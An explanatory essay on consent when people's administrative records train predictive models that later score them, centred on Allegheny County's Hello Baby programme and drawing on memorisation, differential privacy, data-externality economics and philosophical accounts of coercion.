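# Consent when a person's data will train the system that later judges them

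## What is a person agreeing to when their records train a system that will judge them?

Hospitals, welfare offices and insurers keep records on the people they serve, such as diagnoses, claims, court dates and nights spent in a shelter. Many now use those records to build predictive models, which are formulas that estimate how likely some outcome is for a given person. Staff consult the estimate when they decide who gets a home visit, a fraud check or extra care. Training fits the formula to past records whose outcomes the organisation already knows, and scoring applies the finished formula to one person's record. The people whose records are used in training are the model's contributors. Because a hospital or a county serves much the same population from year to year, many contributors are later scored themselves.

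Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a system of this kind. In September 2020 its Department of Human Services (DHS) launched Hello Baby, a programme for parents of newborns. Every family can use a phone line and a website, and families with the most complex needs can get a social worker and a family engagement specialist. The county planned to offer that extra help to only about 650 families a year, out of some 13,000 births, so DHS uses a predictive model to decide whom to approach. The model estimates the chance that the authorities will place the child in foster care before its third birthday. DHS wanted to reach families early because most of the county's deaths and near-deaths from abuse and neglect involved children under three, and in about half of those cases, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Hello Baby Update* (2023), nobody had reported a problem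 to child welfare beforehand.

### How a family's record enters the model

*Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado, 2020) describes how the researchers built the first version. They started with all 52,520 births between 2012 and 2015 to mothers living in the county. For each birth they drew up to 459 facts, or features, from the county's data warehouse, a database that joins the records of many agencies. Of these, 245 concerned the mother, 199 the father and 15 the child. The features included the mother's age, the baby's birthweight, earlier referrals to child welfare, months with a jail booking and days in an emergency shelter. The researchers then marked the 952 children who had gone into foster care before age three. This known outcome is the label, which the model learns to predict.

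They set aside 13,155 births for testing and used the other 39,365 for training. The model is a logistic regression, which has the form

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the estimated chance of removal, each x is one feature of the family, and each b is that feature's weight. Training chooses the b's that best fit the training rows. The researchers used a variant called LASSO, which limits the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. The final tool uses 59 features. To score a new family, the tool puts that family's x's into the formula and keeps the weights fixed.

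A family's record can therefore be used in two ways. It can be one of the 39,365 rows used to train the model, where it helps set weights that affect every family scored afterwards. It can also be the entire input when the model scores that family, and the result then concerns only them. An ethical analysis of the county's other model, which scores calls to the child abuse hotline, treats both uses as a single problem, the difficulty of getting meaningful consent from people whose information goes into the model and who are then assigned a risk profile (Allegheny County DHS, 2019).

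Both routes can apply to the same person. Imagine a woman who has her first child in Pittsburgh in 2014 and her second in early 2023. Her 2014 record had a three-in-four chance of being included in the training data. If it was, it helped set the weights for factors such as past referrals to child welfare. In 2023, the formula applies those weights to her own history, including whatever the county recorded about her and her first child between the two births.

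### What the score predicts, and how well

The model uses removal, a decision by caseworkers and judges, as a proxy for abuse and neglect, which agencies seldom observe directly. In *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025) say they chose removal because the programme aims to reduce the maltreatment that leads to it, and because a removal involves a court and so depends less than an allegation does on who happened to report the family. In the 2020 report, Vaithianathan and colleagues concede that if the child protection system is poor at recognising children in danger, a model that learns from its removals may be too. They checked the scores against outcomes the model had not trained on, and children in the top-scored 5% were about five and a half times as likely as other children to die or nearly die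 from violence, accident or maltreatment. That is decent evidence that the score tracks real danger. But the model was still trained on what the county had decided about the people whose records it used, as well as on what they had done.

Among the births held back for testing, about 19.9% of the children in the top-scored 5% went into foster care by age three, and these children made up about 54.1% of all removals. (The 2025 paper labels the first figure "recall" and the second "precision", the reverse of normal usage.) The top group in the 2020 test had 662 children, so roughly 130 of them later went into care and some 530 did not. This is partly because removals are rare. Only 1.8 births in 100 ended in one, so even if the top 5% had included every child who was removed, they would have made up just 36% of that group.

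So most families with the highest score would have kept their child at home anyway. The paper describes such false alarms as unlikely to do harm, because a high score leads to an offer of help. The errors fell more heavily on non-White children, who made up 27% of births but 56% of the top group. In the test data, 16.0% of non-White children in that group went into care, compared with 24.8% of White children. Rates of a broader set of hardships, such as homelessness or a mother's jailing, were about the same for both.

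### Three permissions

Notices about data use often combine three permissions that a person could give separately: to record something about them, to use the record in training, and to score them.

Families in Allegheny County had little say over whether their data were recorded. Parents have to register a birth, courts and jails keep their own files, and asking for a shelter bed creates a service record. How much a person's agreement counts when they need the bed is a separate question.

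Training a model on those records is a secondary use, meaning a use other than the care or service for which an agency collected them. Government agencies, rather than the families, gave permission for it. Wiseman (2024), in *Targeting Support to Families at Greatest Risk*, reports that DHS and the county health department amended their agreement with the state so that DHS could receive individual birth records for this purpose. No one could have asked the mothers when they gave birth, because DHS began developing Hello Baby in 2016, after the last of the births in the training data. DHS could have written to them later, but Vaithianathan and colleagues state that consent "was not required", because the analysis used secondary administrative data. A university ethics committee in Auckland, where the lead researcher works, approved the study.

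The researchers call the records anonymized, but "de-identified" is more exact, because it means that names and other direct identifiers have been removed but someone may still be able to trace the records to a person. The research dataset carried encrypted keys for each person and each family. Training needs some such link, because the researchers had to connect a birth in 2013 with a removal in 2015. They also kept siblings together so that no family appeared in both the training and the test rows. Removing names keeps researchers from recognizing a contributor, but it has no bearing on whether she would have wanted her record to help set the model's weights.

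Scoring was the one use of their records that families could refuse. Allegheny County DHS made it opt-out, meaning that it scores a family unless the family refuses, rather than opt-in, which would require the family to agree first. According to the department's *Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions*, every family receives a postcard in the hospital and another at home, and has two weeks from its arrival to refuse before DHS runs the model. Parents can also refuse through the website or by telephone. DHS expected to score most families four to six weeks after the birth.

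The programme is opt-in. Outreach workers contact families the model has placed in the upper tiers, and nothing further happens unless a parent agrees. This consent is for a service and is in addition to the three permissions about records.

| | Families with births in 2012–2015 | Families with births since September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Little or no choice | Little or no choice |
| Use in training | Nobody asked them | The county's FAQ offers no way to refuse |
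| Scoring | None for those births, which came before the tool | Yes, unless the family opts out |
| Joining the programme | Did not yet exist | Only if a parent agrees |

The imaginary mother of two is both someone whose data trained the model and someone it scores. If she had sent back the postcard in 2023, DHS would not have scored her for her second child, but her 2014 row would have stayed in the training data and still affected the model's weights. If she had been able to withdraw the 2014 row, DHS could still have scored her in 2023.

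It is unclear whether her 2023 record could be used to train a later version. In September 2023, DHS was introducing a new model that does not need data from birth records. In its update that month, DHS did not specify which families' records trained the model.

Each row also describes more than one person. The candidate features include 199 about fathers, among them court cases, jail bookings and stays in shelters. Vaithianathan and colleagues say that mothers receive the postcard at the birthing hospital. A father who lives elsewhere may never see it, but the score may still draw on his history.

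### How much consent a postcard can carry

Medical and research ethics usually require four things for informed consent. The person must have the capacity to make the decision, receive the information that matters to it, understand that information, and choose voluntarily, free of coercion or undue pressure. A signed form is imperfect evidence of all four, and an unreturned postcard is weaker evidence because it doesn't distinguish a parent who read it and approved from one who never opened the envelope.

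Much of Allegheny County's written explanation of its predictive risk model reaches parents too late to help them decide about scoring. *Answers for Parents about the Predictive Risk Model* (2020), from the county's Department of Human Services (DHS), gives staff fairly candid replies to the question "Why are you calling me?" Staff can say that DHS matches birth records with records of other services, and that a model uses them to show how likely the family is to be involved with child welfare in the future. But DHS has already run the model by the time of the call, and the replies do not mention training. In the county's *Hello Baby Implementation Guide* (2022), the opening script had callers explain that the phone number came from the Hello Baby outreach team. The script did not mention the model, and callers were to use prepared answers if a family asked how they had got its details.

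Parents therefore depended on the hospital handout, the postcards and the website for information before the two weeks ran out. Some of the county's public wording could mislead. An older version of its web page, Allegheny County DHS's *Hello Baby*, said that "each family that chooses to participate" would fall into a tier according to the model. A reader could easily think that families are scored only after they decide to join, when they are scored before. The FAQ described a 20% removal rate in the top group as "around 1 in 4".

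The county may also have started scoring families earlier. DHS had waited some weeks to score them partly because it needed the birth record, which the 2023 version does not require. Wiseman adds that by early 2024 the county was identifying some families before birth, from hospital records of prenatal visits. It is unclear whether the model scored them at that point. If it did, a postcard handed over after delivery would reach families who had already been scored.

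### The reviewers' doubts and the county's reply

DHS commissioned two outside ethics reviews before the launch, one from Michael Veale of University College London and one from Deborah Daro of Chapin Hall, a child welfare research centre at the University of Chicago. Both thought the programme could be defended but had reservations. DHS has changed the design since Veale wrote his review in early 2019.

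Daro questioned the opt-out itself. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020), she argued that "passive consent" is appropriate only when the procedure carries minimal risk and getting written approval is impractical. She asked whether an institutional review board, a committee that vets research on human subjects, had approved the approach. If not, she said, the county would have to explain why it was not asking parents to opt in. DHS replied that the passive consent covered only running the model, "which commits clients to nothing", since a family can still decline every service. It added that the county has no institutional review board.

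This reply addresses the first condition but not the second. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, an advocacy group that campaigns against what it sees as needless removals, criticises this omission in *Cutting through the spin about predictive analytics in child welfare* (2022). It argues that a box for "yes" is as practical as a box for "no", so the opt-out fails Daro's own test. The group seems to be right about practicality, since hospital staff already hand every new mother something about Hello Baby and could also hand her a form to sign. But DHS would lose coverage, because many parents would leave the form blank, perhaps including those the programme is most meant to find. That is a serious loss and could support an honest case for opt-out, but it doesn't show that asking for consent is infeasible.

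It is harder to settle whether the risk is minimal. DHS is right that a score does not oblige a family to do anything, but it can still have effects, and the county's documents are inconsistent about how long it is kept. The FAQ for parents says that DHS will not keep the information generated by the algorithm on file. In its reply to the reviewers, however, DHS wrote that it would permanently keep the databases, for everyone it scores, for research and validation, though caseworkers and service providers would not have access. Even if DHS deleted the scores, Veale (2019) pointed out in *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project*, anyone with a copy of the model and the family's record could have the score "trivially recalculated". His larger worry was function creep, the gradual spread of a system to purposes that nobody approved at the start.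 DHS has pledged to use this model only for voluntary support, but the value of that pledge depends on what holds the county to it.

Accepting the services also carries an indirect risk, because the law requires the home visitors to report suspected abuse. In its FAQ, DHS answers "Possibly" to the question of whether accepting them makes a report to child protection more likely, but it cites outside research to argue that any such effect is trivial. A family can avoid this risk by declining the visits, which supports the county's view that the decision with real consequences comes later and is an opt-in.

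Two of Veale's points bear on the opt-out, though it was not his main concern. He warned that explanations can burden the people least able to deal with them, in this case women who have just given birth, many of whom are in difficulty. He meant explanations of why DHS had offered a family services, but the point applies at least as well to a card that arrives in a maternity ward. He also objected to making the model the only way into the intensive services, partly because some families want to avoid data collection. DHS addressed this objection by allowing hospitals and community organisations to refer a family whatever its score, and parents to refer themselves. DHS also stated that opting out would not affect an open child welfare case. On paper at least, a family lost very little by refusing the score, which counts in the county's favour on voluntariness.

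California's Department of Social Services, in a statement quoted by NCCPR, called scoring whole populations of newborns unethical and said it would not do it. It thought an agency should not single out families with no child welfare history uninvited, so a better postcard would not have resolved its objection.

### How many families said no

DHS's 2020 documents and 2023 update do not give the number of families who refused scoring, and neither does the 2025 paper by Vaithianathan and colleagues. Daro had suggested that even aggregate numbers would help show whether the parents who opted out disproportionately had the characteristics that worried the county. DHS answered that its evaluation would compare families who take part with families who choose not to. That comparison is about joining the programme and could leave refusals of the score uncounted.

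Figures do exist for the later stages. Between September 2020 and June 2023, Allegheny County DHS counted 30,682 births and identified 6,218 families for the two upper tiers, of whom 2,355 enrolled (37.9%). For 2023, when the programme covered the whole county, Allegheny County DHS (2024) put enrolment among higher-need families at 40%. DHS also reported that no family had objected to being contacted. This is mildly reassuring about the phone calls, but families who had already opted out would not have been called because of a score.

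Based on the enrolment figures, about 3,860 of the families DHS had singled out did not join. Some declined, and outreach workers never reached others. Declining ended the offer of help, but DHS had already scored every family the model picked out.

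## What does one person's refusal change in the model, and what does a whole group's refusal change?

If families in Allegheny County had been able to keep their records out of training, the effect of one family's refusal would have depended mostly on how many other families in the data resembled that family.

### One record more or less

Statisticians measure the effect of a record by leaving it out. They train the model once on all the records and again on all but one, then compare the scores that the missing person gets from the two versions. The difference is the record's leave-one-out influence on that person's own score:

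influence of record i = f_D(xᵢ) − f_D∖i(xᵢ)

Here D is the full set of training records, D∖i is the same set without person i's data, xᵢ is person i's profile, and f is the score from a model trained on the set written beside f.

A very simple model groups people with identical profiles and scores each person by the share of the group's past members who had the outcome. If 1,000 people share a profile and 120 of them had the outcome, each scores 120/1,000, or 12.0%. One refusal would change this score too little for a caseworker to notice. If one of the 120 refuses, the score falls to 119/999, or 11.9%. If one of the other 880 refuses instead, it rises to 120/999, which still rounds to 12.0%.

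In a group of ten people, two of whom had the outcome, the score is 20%. If one of those two refuses, the score drops to 1/9, or 11.1%. An agency that acts on any score above 15% would then take no action against anyone in the group, including the nine who did not refuse.

In general, one refusal changes the score by (p − y)/(n − 1), where p is the old score, n is the size of the group, and y is 1 if the person who refused had the outcome and 0 if not. Each person's influence therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to the size of the group, and it is larger for people who had an uncommon outcome. In the group of 1,000, each of the 120 people who had the outcome has about seven times as much influence as each of the 880 who did not.

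Most working models have no separate groups. In the Hello Baby model, every family with a given feature shares that feature's weight, so one row among 39,365 could usually change the 59 weights only slightly. Each row for a case that ended in foster care mattered more, because there were only about 710 of them, assuming the researchers split the removals in the same proportion as the births. To measure each row's influence exactly, they would have had to retrain the model 39,365 times. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022) traces them to work by Cook and Weisberg in 1980. *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (2024) offers a faster version that handles removing k records the same way as removing one.

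### Why rare profiles are exposed

Someone whose combination of traits appears only once in the data is a group of one. With that record, the simple model gives the person a score of 0% or 100%, depending on what happened to them. Without it, the model has nothing to go on. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, used this contrast to define memorisation:

mem(i) = Pr[a model trained on D gives i's recorded label] − Pr[a model trained on D∖i gives i's recorded label]

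A value near 1 means the model gets this person right only because their correct answer was in its training data. For a member of a large group, the value is close to 0.

Feldman proved that when data contain many rare types, a model often has to memorise them to be as accurate as possible. Suppose a hospital trains a model on 50,000 records, and one shows a combination of illnesses found in no other. If about one patient in 50,000 has that combination, another may well turn up soon, and a model that memorised the first will do better on the second. If only one patient in ten million has it, memorising the record will probably help nobody else. The hospital can't tell from a single record which is true, so a model built for accuracy has to memorise the record either way.

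A model can make many more errors if it doesn't fit samples that are the only one of their type. Feldman worked through a case with 50,000 samples and 50,000 types, whose frequencies fell steadily from the most common to the rarest. About 17% of the samples were the only one of their type. Failing to fit them would raise the model's error rate by about seven percentage points, when the lowest achievable error rate was about 15%.

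This matters especially for contributors whom the same organisation will score later. Suppose a welfare office wrongly recorded a fraud finding against a claimant. If the data included many similar claimants, their records would outweigh the mistake. If it included none, a flexible model may memorise the false finding and give the claimant a high fraud score next time. Feldman's result covers some of these errors, because a model trained on only one example of a type is usually most accurate when it fits that example's label.

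The benefit to other people is less certain. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, distinguishes a record's influence on its own prediction from its influence on anyone else's. Models tend to memorise all records of rare types, but only some of those records noticeably improve a prediction for another person, and they look the same as useless or mislabelled ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that the benefit is wider, because memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. A person with a rare profile who refuses may therefore change their own score a great deal without making other people's predictions much worse, or may remove the one example that would have helped the next person with a similar profile.

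It is unclear how far the theory applies to ordinary administrative data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of the field, makes this reservation about the theoretical results, and Feldman's motivating evidence came largely from image and text datasets. A logistic regression with 59 weights has little capacity to memorise anyone. This gives an unusual family some protection against exposure, but it also means that more common families largely determine the weights the county uses to judge that family. Feldman's analysis helps explain why limiting memorisation can reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones.

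### The promise of differential privacy

A rare record can also leak to outsiders. If the ten-person group's score falls from 20% to 11.1% when one member withdraws, anyone who sees the change can work out that this member had the outcome. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, call this a differencing attack. In their example, an attacker asks how many people in a medical database have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it, and subtracts.

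Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on such leaks. As Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, defines it, a randomised procedure K has ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in at most one person's row, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

K could be the training of a model with random noise added. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one row can affect the result, and a smaller ε means more privacy. For ε = 0.1, e^0.1 is about 1.105, so including someone's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. The two datasets are interchangeable in the definition, so including the record can lower the probability by no more than the same factor. If a family would have a 5% chance of landing in the top tier without its row, its chance with the row included must be between about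 4.5% and 5.5%.

The noise makes scores less accurate, especially for small groups. Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018) explain in *Differential Privacy* that an analyst can protect a count by adding random noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 14 when ε is 0.1. Adding or subtracting 14 from the 120 outcomes in the group of 1,000 gives a score of 13.4% or 10.6%, which may be good enough. In the group of ten, noise of that size is much larger than the count of two, so the score is useless. Better techniques exist, but privacy still conflicts with accuracy. Feldman cites experiments from 2017 in which a private model read photographed house numbers with 82.7% accuracy, against 92.8% for the same model trained without privacy.

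The guarantee also weakens with repeated use, because the values of ε add up. A county that retrained its model every year for ten years at ε = 0.1 would reach a total of 1, which allows a factor of about 2.7. The guarantee is also weaker for a person who has several rows in the data. A mother with three births in the Hello Baby data would have had three rows, so protection at 0.1 per row would amount to 0.3 for her. Dwork calls the choice of ε a "social question". The US standards agency NIST, which in 2025 published guidelines for judging such guarantees, considers the technology relatively mature but says that a lack of standards makes it harder to use well.

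### Others' data still produce the rule

Dwork and Roth acknowledge that their approach does not protect people from the effects of a study's conclusions. If a medical database shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer that knows a certain man smokes may raise his premium, whether or not he was in the study. In their view, the study has not violated his privacy, because he is affected by its conclusions rather than by his presence in the data. He may also benefit if he learns of the risk and joins a programme to stop smoking.

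Nissim and colleagues give figures for a similar case. Gertrude, who is 65, pays $1,000 a year for life insurance. She declines to join a medical study, which then finds that coffee drinkers are more likely to have a stroke. Gertrude drinks coffee, so her insurer doubles its estimate of her chance of dying that year from 1% to 2% and charges her $2,000. Her refusal did not prevent the $1,000 increase, because it came from other people's data. Had she joined, and had the researchers published only results with ε = 0.01, her own data could have added at most $20 to her premium.

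The paper concludes that a contributor can't expect better protection than she would get by staying out, since she can't stop others from taking part. That is why the guarantee is worth having, but it also limits what "private" can honestly mean to her. A hospital could train its model with strong differential privacy and still use it to put a patient who refused at the back of the queue.

Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, describe a "tyranny of the minority", in which the few people who disclose something about themselves determine what a company can infer about everyone who shares their more visible traits. Their example is the American retailer Target, whose analysts identified the shopping habits that set apart women on its baby shower registry. They then searched for the same habits among other customers, who had told the shop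 nothing about a pregnancy.

A minority is enough because a model can estimate a rate from fairly few people. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 people with the same profile refuse, and that the 100 who remain are a random selection. The score would still be centred on 12% and would usually fall between 9% and 15%. This holds only if the people who remain are representative. If half of the 120 people with the outcome refuse and everyone else stays, the score falls to 60/940, or 6.4%, although only 6% of the group has refused. Studies of real opt-outs have tried to measure this kind of bias.

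Mühlhoff (2023), in *Predictive privacy*, argues that the smoker does have a privacy complaint. He defines a violation of predictive privacy as predicting personal information about someone without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment, even if the prediction is wrong. Mühlhoff describes a "prediction gap" between knowing that smokers get cancer more often and treating one smoker as a future cancer patient, which requires a guess about that person. The people whose data make the prediction possible may all have consented, and their data may not include names. So when a platform asks one user for consent, Mühlhoff says, that user is deciding on behalf of many others.

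Mühlhoff's shorter essay, *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination and social sorting*, calls predictive privacy and differential privacy "antagonists" because a promise of anonymity makes people more willing to supply the data companies use to build predictive models. The essay suggests that industry promotes differential privacy for this reason, but gives no evidence of the motive. Its more modest point holds up, since differential privacy was never meant to stop the insurer. The two sides agree about what happens to the smoker, but disagree about whether he has a claim against the prediction itself or only against misuse of his own record.

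But Mühlhoff's definition is very broad. If a Hello Baby family never opened its postcard, the program predicted its risk without its knowledge and might have offered it extra help as a result. The definition would count this unequal treatment as a violation, although many such families may have been glad of the offer. Mühlhoff accepts that prediction has good uses and offers a second definition, which concerns protecting the whole community from the power of large data processors. This definition fits the problem better, but it doesn't give individual parents a way to consent or refuse.

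### When the whole group refuses

Differential privacy limits one person's influence on the model, and the limit loosens as more people act together. Nissim and colleagues show that the bound grows from ε for one person to k times ε for k people. At ε = 0.1, they expect meaningful protection for groups of up to about ten people and almost none for groups of a hundred. This is deliberate, because a model could not learn anything if the influence of every group were hidden. A group can therefore change the model even when none of its members could do so alone.

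Suppose all 1,000 people with the profile refuse. The data still include 100,000 other people, of whom 4,000 had the outcome. With no records for this profile, the simple model assigns everyone with the profile the pooled rate of 4%.

| Who refuses | Records left for this profile | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 120 outcomes in 1,000 | 12.0% |
| One person who had the outcome | 119 in 999 | 11.9% |
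| 900 people at random | About 12 in 100 | Usually 9–15% |
| Half of those who had the outcome | 60 in 940 | 6.4% |
| Everybody | None | 4.0% (pooled) |

The group's real risk has not changed. Among another 1,000 people with the same profile next year, about 120 will have the outcome, but the model will predict 40. Whether that harms them depends on what the organisation does with a high score. Suppose it acts on any score above 10%. If the model predicts emergency admissions and a high score brings a nurse's visit, the whole group loses the visits, including the 120 or so people who needed them most. If it predicts fraud findings and a high score brings an investigation, refusal spares about 880 people who had done nothing wrong. The office also misses about 120 cases it would have wanted to find, which costs whoever funds the benefit money.

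Refusal has the opposite effect on a group whose real rate is below the pooled one. If people with a true risk of 1% all withheld their records, their score would rise to 4%. To refuse wisely, a group would have to know how its own risk compares with everyone else's and what the organisation will do with the scores, and trust that the use will not change. A score built to offer help might later be used to open investigations, the kind of function creep Veale worried about in Allegheny County. A refusal that had harmed the group would then begin to protect it.

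A logistic regression would score the missing group by adding up weights learned from other people who share some of its features, rather than giving it the pooled average. The result could be too high or too low. Where places are limited, as in Hello Baby's most intensive tier, if refusal lowered one group's scores, other families with a lower real risk would take its places.

### Why refusals seldom add up

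Groups seldom refuse together, and their members have little reason to start. In the fraud model, where the cut-off is 10%, 23 of the 120 people with a fraud finding would have to refuse to bring the group's score below the line. That would leave 97 findings among 977 people, or 9.9%. One person who refuses alone lowers the score by less than a tenth of a percentage point and stays on the list. Under the nurse-visit model, the same 23 refusals would cause all 977 people who had agreed to training to lose their visits. Refusal can therefore harm others too, though most of the literature focuses on how people who share data expose those who don't.

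When one person's data reveal something about other people, economists call the effect an externality. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, model a company that buys data from consumers and sells what it learns to a producer. In one version of the model, each consumer is willing to pay θ + θᵢ for the product, where θ is common to everyone and θᵢ is personal. Other consumers' data help reveal θ, so the company can learn much of what it wants to know about a person without data from that person. It has to pay each consumer only for the harm that her own disclosure does to her, not for what others' data reveal about her or what hers reveal about them. As the number of consumers grows, each one's data add less to the total information, and the gap between the price of the data and their social value widens.

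In the model, the company also prefers to collect data without identities when consumers are alike in advance. It sells the producer knowledge about the market as a whole and still captures the value of that knowledge. The company would choose anonymous data for its own profit, whereas health systems often present de-identification as a concession to patients.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Too Much Data* that people share more data than is good for them as a group. Once other people's data have revealed something about a user, she has less reason to protect her own, so she accepts a low price for them. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse. Under some conditions, closing the data market would leave people better off, though the paper also proposes a scheme of mediated sharing that would improve on the open market.

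These are models of markets, and a patient or benefit claimant is seldom paid for a record and seldom has another provider to turn to. The claims about prices therefore don't carry over directly, but the weak incentive to refuse does. Bergemann and colleagues stress that the externality can be helpful or harmful, depending on the data and how they are used, and mention drivers whose location data help others avoid traffic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concentrates on the harms and concludes that rules about what an organisation may collect from a person cannot prevent harm from inferences based on someone else's data, if that other person validly agreed to provide them.

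### When others read refusal as a bad sign

A person might refuse scoring as well as training, or withhold the information that scoring needs. Peppet (2011) argues in *Unraveling Privacy* that such a refusal can be self-defeating.

Suppose five people apply for insurance, and their chances of making a claim are 4%, 8%, 12%, 16% and 20%. Each knows their own figure and can easily prove it. The insurer knows only the range. If all five keep quiet, it charges everyone for the average risk of 12%. The people at 4% and 8% can get a lower price by disclosing, and when they do, the average among the other three rises to 16%. Now the person at 12% gains by disclosing, which raises the average of the last two to 18%, so the person at 16% discloses too. The insurer concludes that the only applicant still silent is the one at 20%. All five controlled whether to disclose their information, but anyone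 who kept it private would end up paying the highest price.

Economists call this process unravelling. Peppet saw it beginning in car insurance, where the American company Progressive gave discounts of up to 25% to drivers who let it monitor their driving. Global Rainmakers was installing iris scanners in León, Mexico, in a scheme that was mandatory for people with a criminal conviction and voluntary for everyone else. One of its executives expected everybody to sign up eventually, because "opting out actually puts more of a flag on you".

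Peppet does not think privacy must always unravel. In the insurance example, the insurer could draw its conclusion only because proof was easy to provide and it knew that every silent applicant could have provided it. When many people stay silent because they never read the letter, an organisation can infer much less from silence. An opt-in system therefore protects people who decline, since they look the same as those who forgot. Under an opt-out system like Allegheny County's, a parent has to act to refuse, and that may stand out. Nissim and colleagues warn in a footnote that opting out may harm people by drawing attention to them. One possible legal remedy Peppet lists is a "don't use" rule, which would forbid an organisation to act on certain information.

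An organisation can infer less from a refusal that covers only training. If it honours the refusal, the training data leaves out the people who refused, so the model cannot learn what happened to them or attach a weight to refusing. Staff who see the refusal on file could still draw conclusions from it.

### What an individual can protect

Refusing to let their data train the model protects someone with an ordinary profile very little, because thousands of similar records would produce nearly the same score. Refusal can protect someone more if their record is unusual or wrong and the model is flexible and trained without differential privacy, because such a model could memorise the record and reproduce it as a prediction. Differential privacy with a small ε removes most of this benefit, because it already limits how much any one record can affect the model. Refusing to be scored can stop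 a prediction about that person, as long as the organisation neither penalises the refusal nor guesses the answer by other means.

People may also refuse for reasons unrelated to their own scores. A mother who thinks the county removes too many children may not want her family's history to help predict the next removal, even if the model's weights would be the same without it. A consent form can let her withhold that history. But it gives her no say over whether the county builds the model or what it does to families with high scores, and those decisions will affect her whether she signs or not.

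## When is agreement valid if the person depends on the service?

Joan, a hypothetical client, has multiple sclerosis and receives 40 hours of home care a week from a public agency. An assessor visits her once a year, records what she can and can't do, and sets her hours. The agency plans to train a model on past assessments to predict the hours assessors awarded, and to let the model set everyone's hours from next year. The agency sends Joan a form asking to include her assessments in the training data, but the model will set her hours whether or not she signs.

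Joan's record would probably make little difference to the model, but the agency might still wrong her by using it without permission. A valid agreement would remove that wrong. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, calls this the "moral magic" of consent, a phrase he takes from the philosopher Heidi Hurd. Philosophers disagree about when consent fails to have this effect, especially when the party asking for it controls something the other person can't do without.

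### When refusing would end the care

Suppose the agency tells Joan that it will stop her care unless she signs. Most modern discussion of such cases starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets out his conditions. Under them, the agency coerces Joan if it wants to keep her from refusing and tells her that refusing will have a consequence that makes it less attractive, and if she believes this and signs partly to avoid the consequence.

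On Nozick's account, whether the agency coerced Joan depends partly on why she signed. Another claimant may get the same letter and sign because he hopes the model will be fairer than his assessor. The agency has then coerced Joan but not him, though both signed the same form. It therefore can't use signed forms to show that anyone agreed freely.

A travel agent who provides holidays only to people who pay also attaches a consequence to refusing. Nozick separates threats from offers by comparing each proposal with a baseline, which is how things would normally go without it. A threat leaves the person worse off than the baseline if she refuses, and an offer doesn't. Joan has 40 hours now and would otherwise keep them, so the agency is threatening her.

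The baseline is harder to fix for Peter, a new applicant who has no care yet. The agency will give him 30 hours if he signs and none if he doesn't, which looks like an offer compared with his life today. Nozick shows why that comparison isn't enough with the example of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is better than an ordinary morning, but nobody should be beating the slave at all. When the expected course of events differs from the morally required one, Nozick uses whichever the recipient prefers as the baseline. If Peter has a right to care, he would prefer the course in which he gets it, so the agency is threatening him too.

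In his 1987 book on coercion, Alan Wertheimer relies on the moral baseline alone. He argues that a proposal is coercive if refusing would leave the person worse off than she ought to be and she has no reasonable choice but to give in. Joan has a right to her care and can't get out of bed without it, so her case meets both parts of the test. *Payment in challenge studies*, a paper on paying volunteers whom researchers deliberately infect, words the first part as leaving people worse off than they would otherwise be. The two wordings give the same answer for a volunteer who could stay at home, but not for Peter. Under the second wording, an agency could turn a threat into an offer by wrongly withholding his care before it asked him to sign.

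Now suppose Peter has no right to the care because it is a discretionary extra, like the home visits in Hello Baby. Wertheimer would then call the proposal an offer, and Peter's consent could be valid. David Zimmerman argued in 1981 that some offers are also coercive, when the person making them actively keeps the other from something better. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an employer on an island pays a destitute worker a pittance and prevents anyone from building a boat. A care agency would be doing something similar if it barred claimants from taking their budget in cash and hiring their own carers.

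According to Kiener's *Coercion*, Joel Feinberg thought an offer could coerce whenever it left someone with no choice but to comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence, even if the person making the offer had not caused the predicament. His example is a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother has sex with him.

Feinberg's account probably comes closest to how Peter would feel, but it would invalidate too many genuine consents. A patient who will die without an operation also has no acceptable alternative, yet surgeons rightly rely on her agreement. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* likewise argues that people can choose voluntarily in circumstances they would never have wanted. Kiener notes that philosophers who define coercion without moral terms often admit that they need a further value judgement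 to explain when it invalidates consent. Joan's consent is invalid on any of these accounts, because the agency is threatening to take away care she has a right to unless she agrees to a use of her data that her care doesn't require. The theories differ on discretionary services, where an agency can avoid the problem by not making the service conditional on training.

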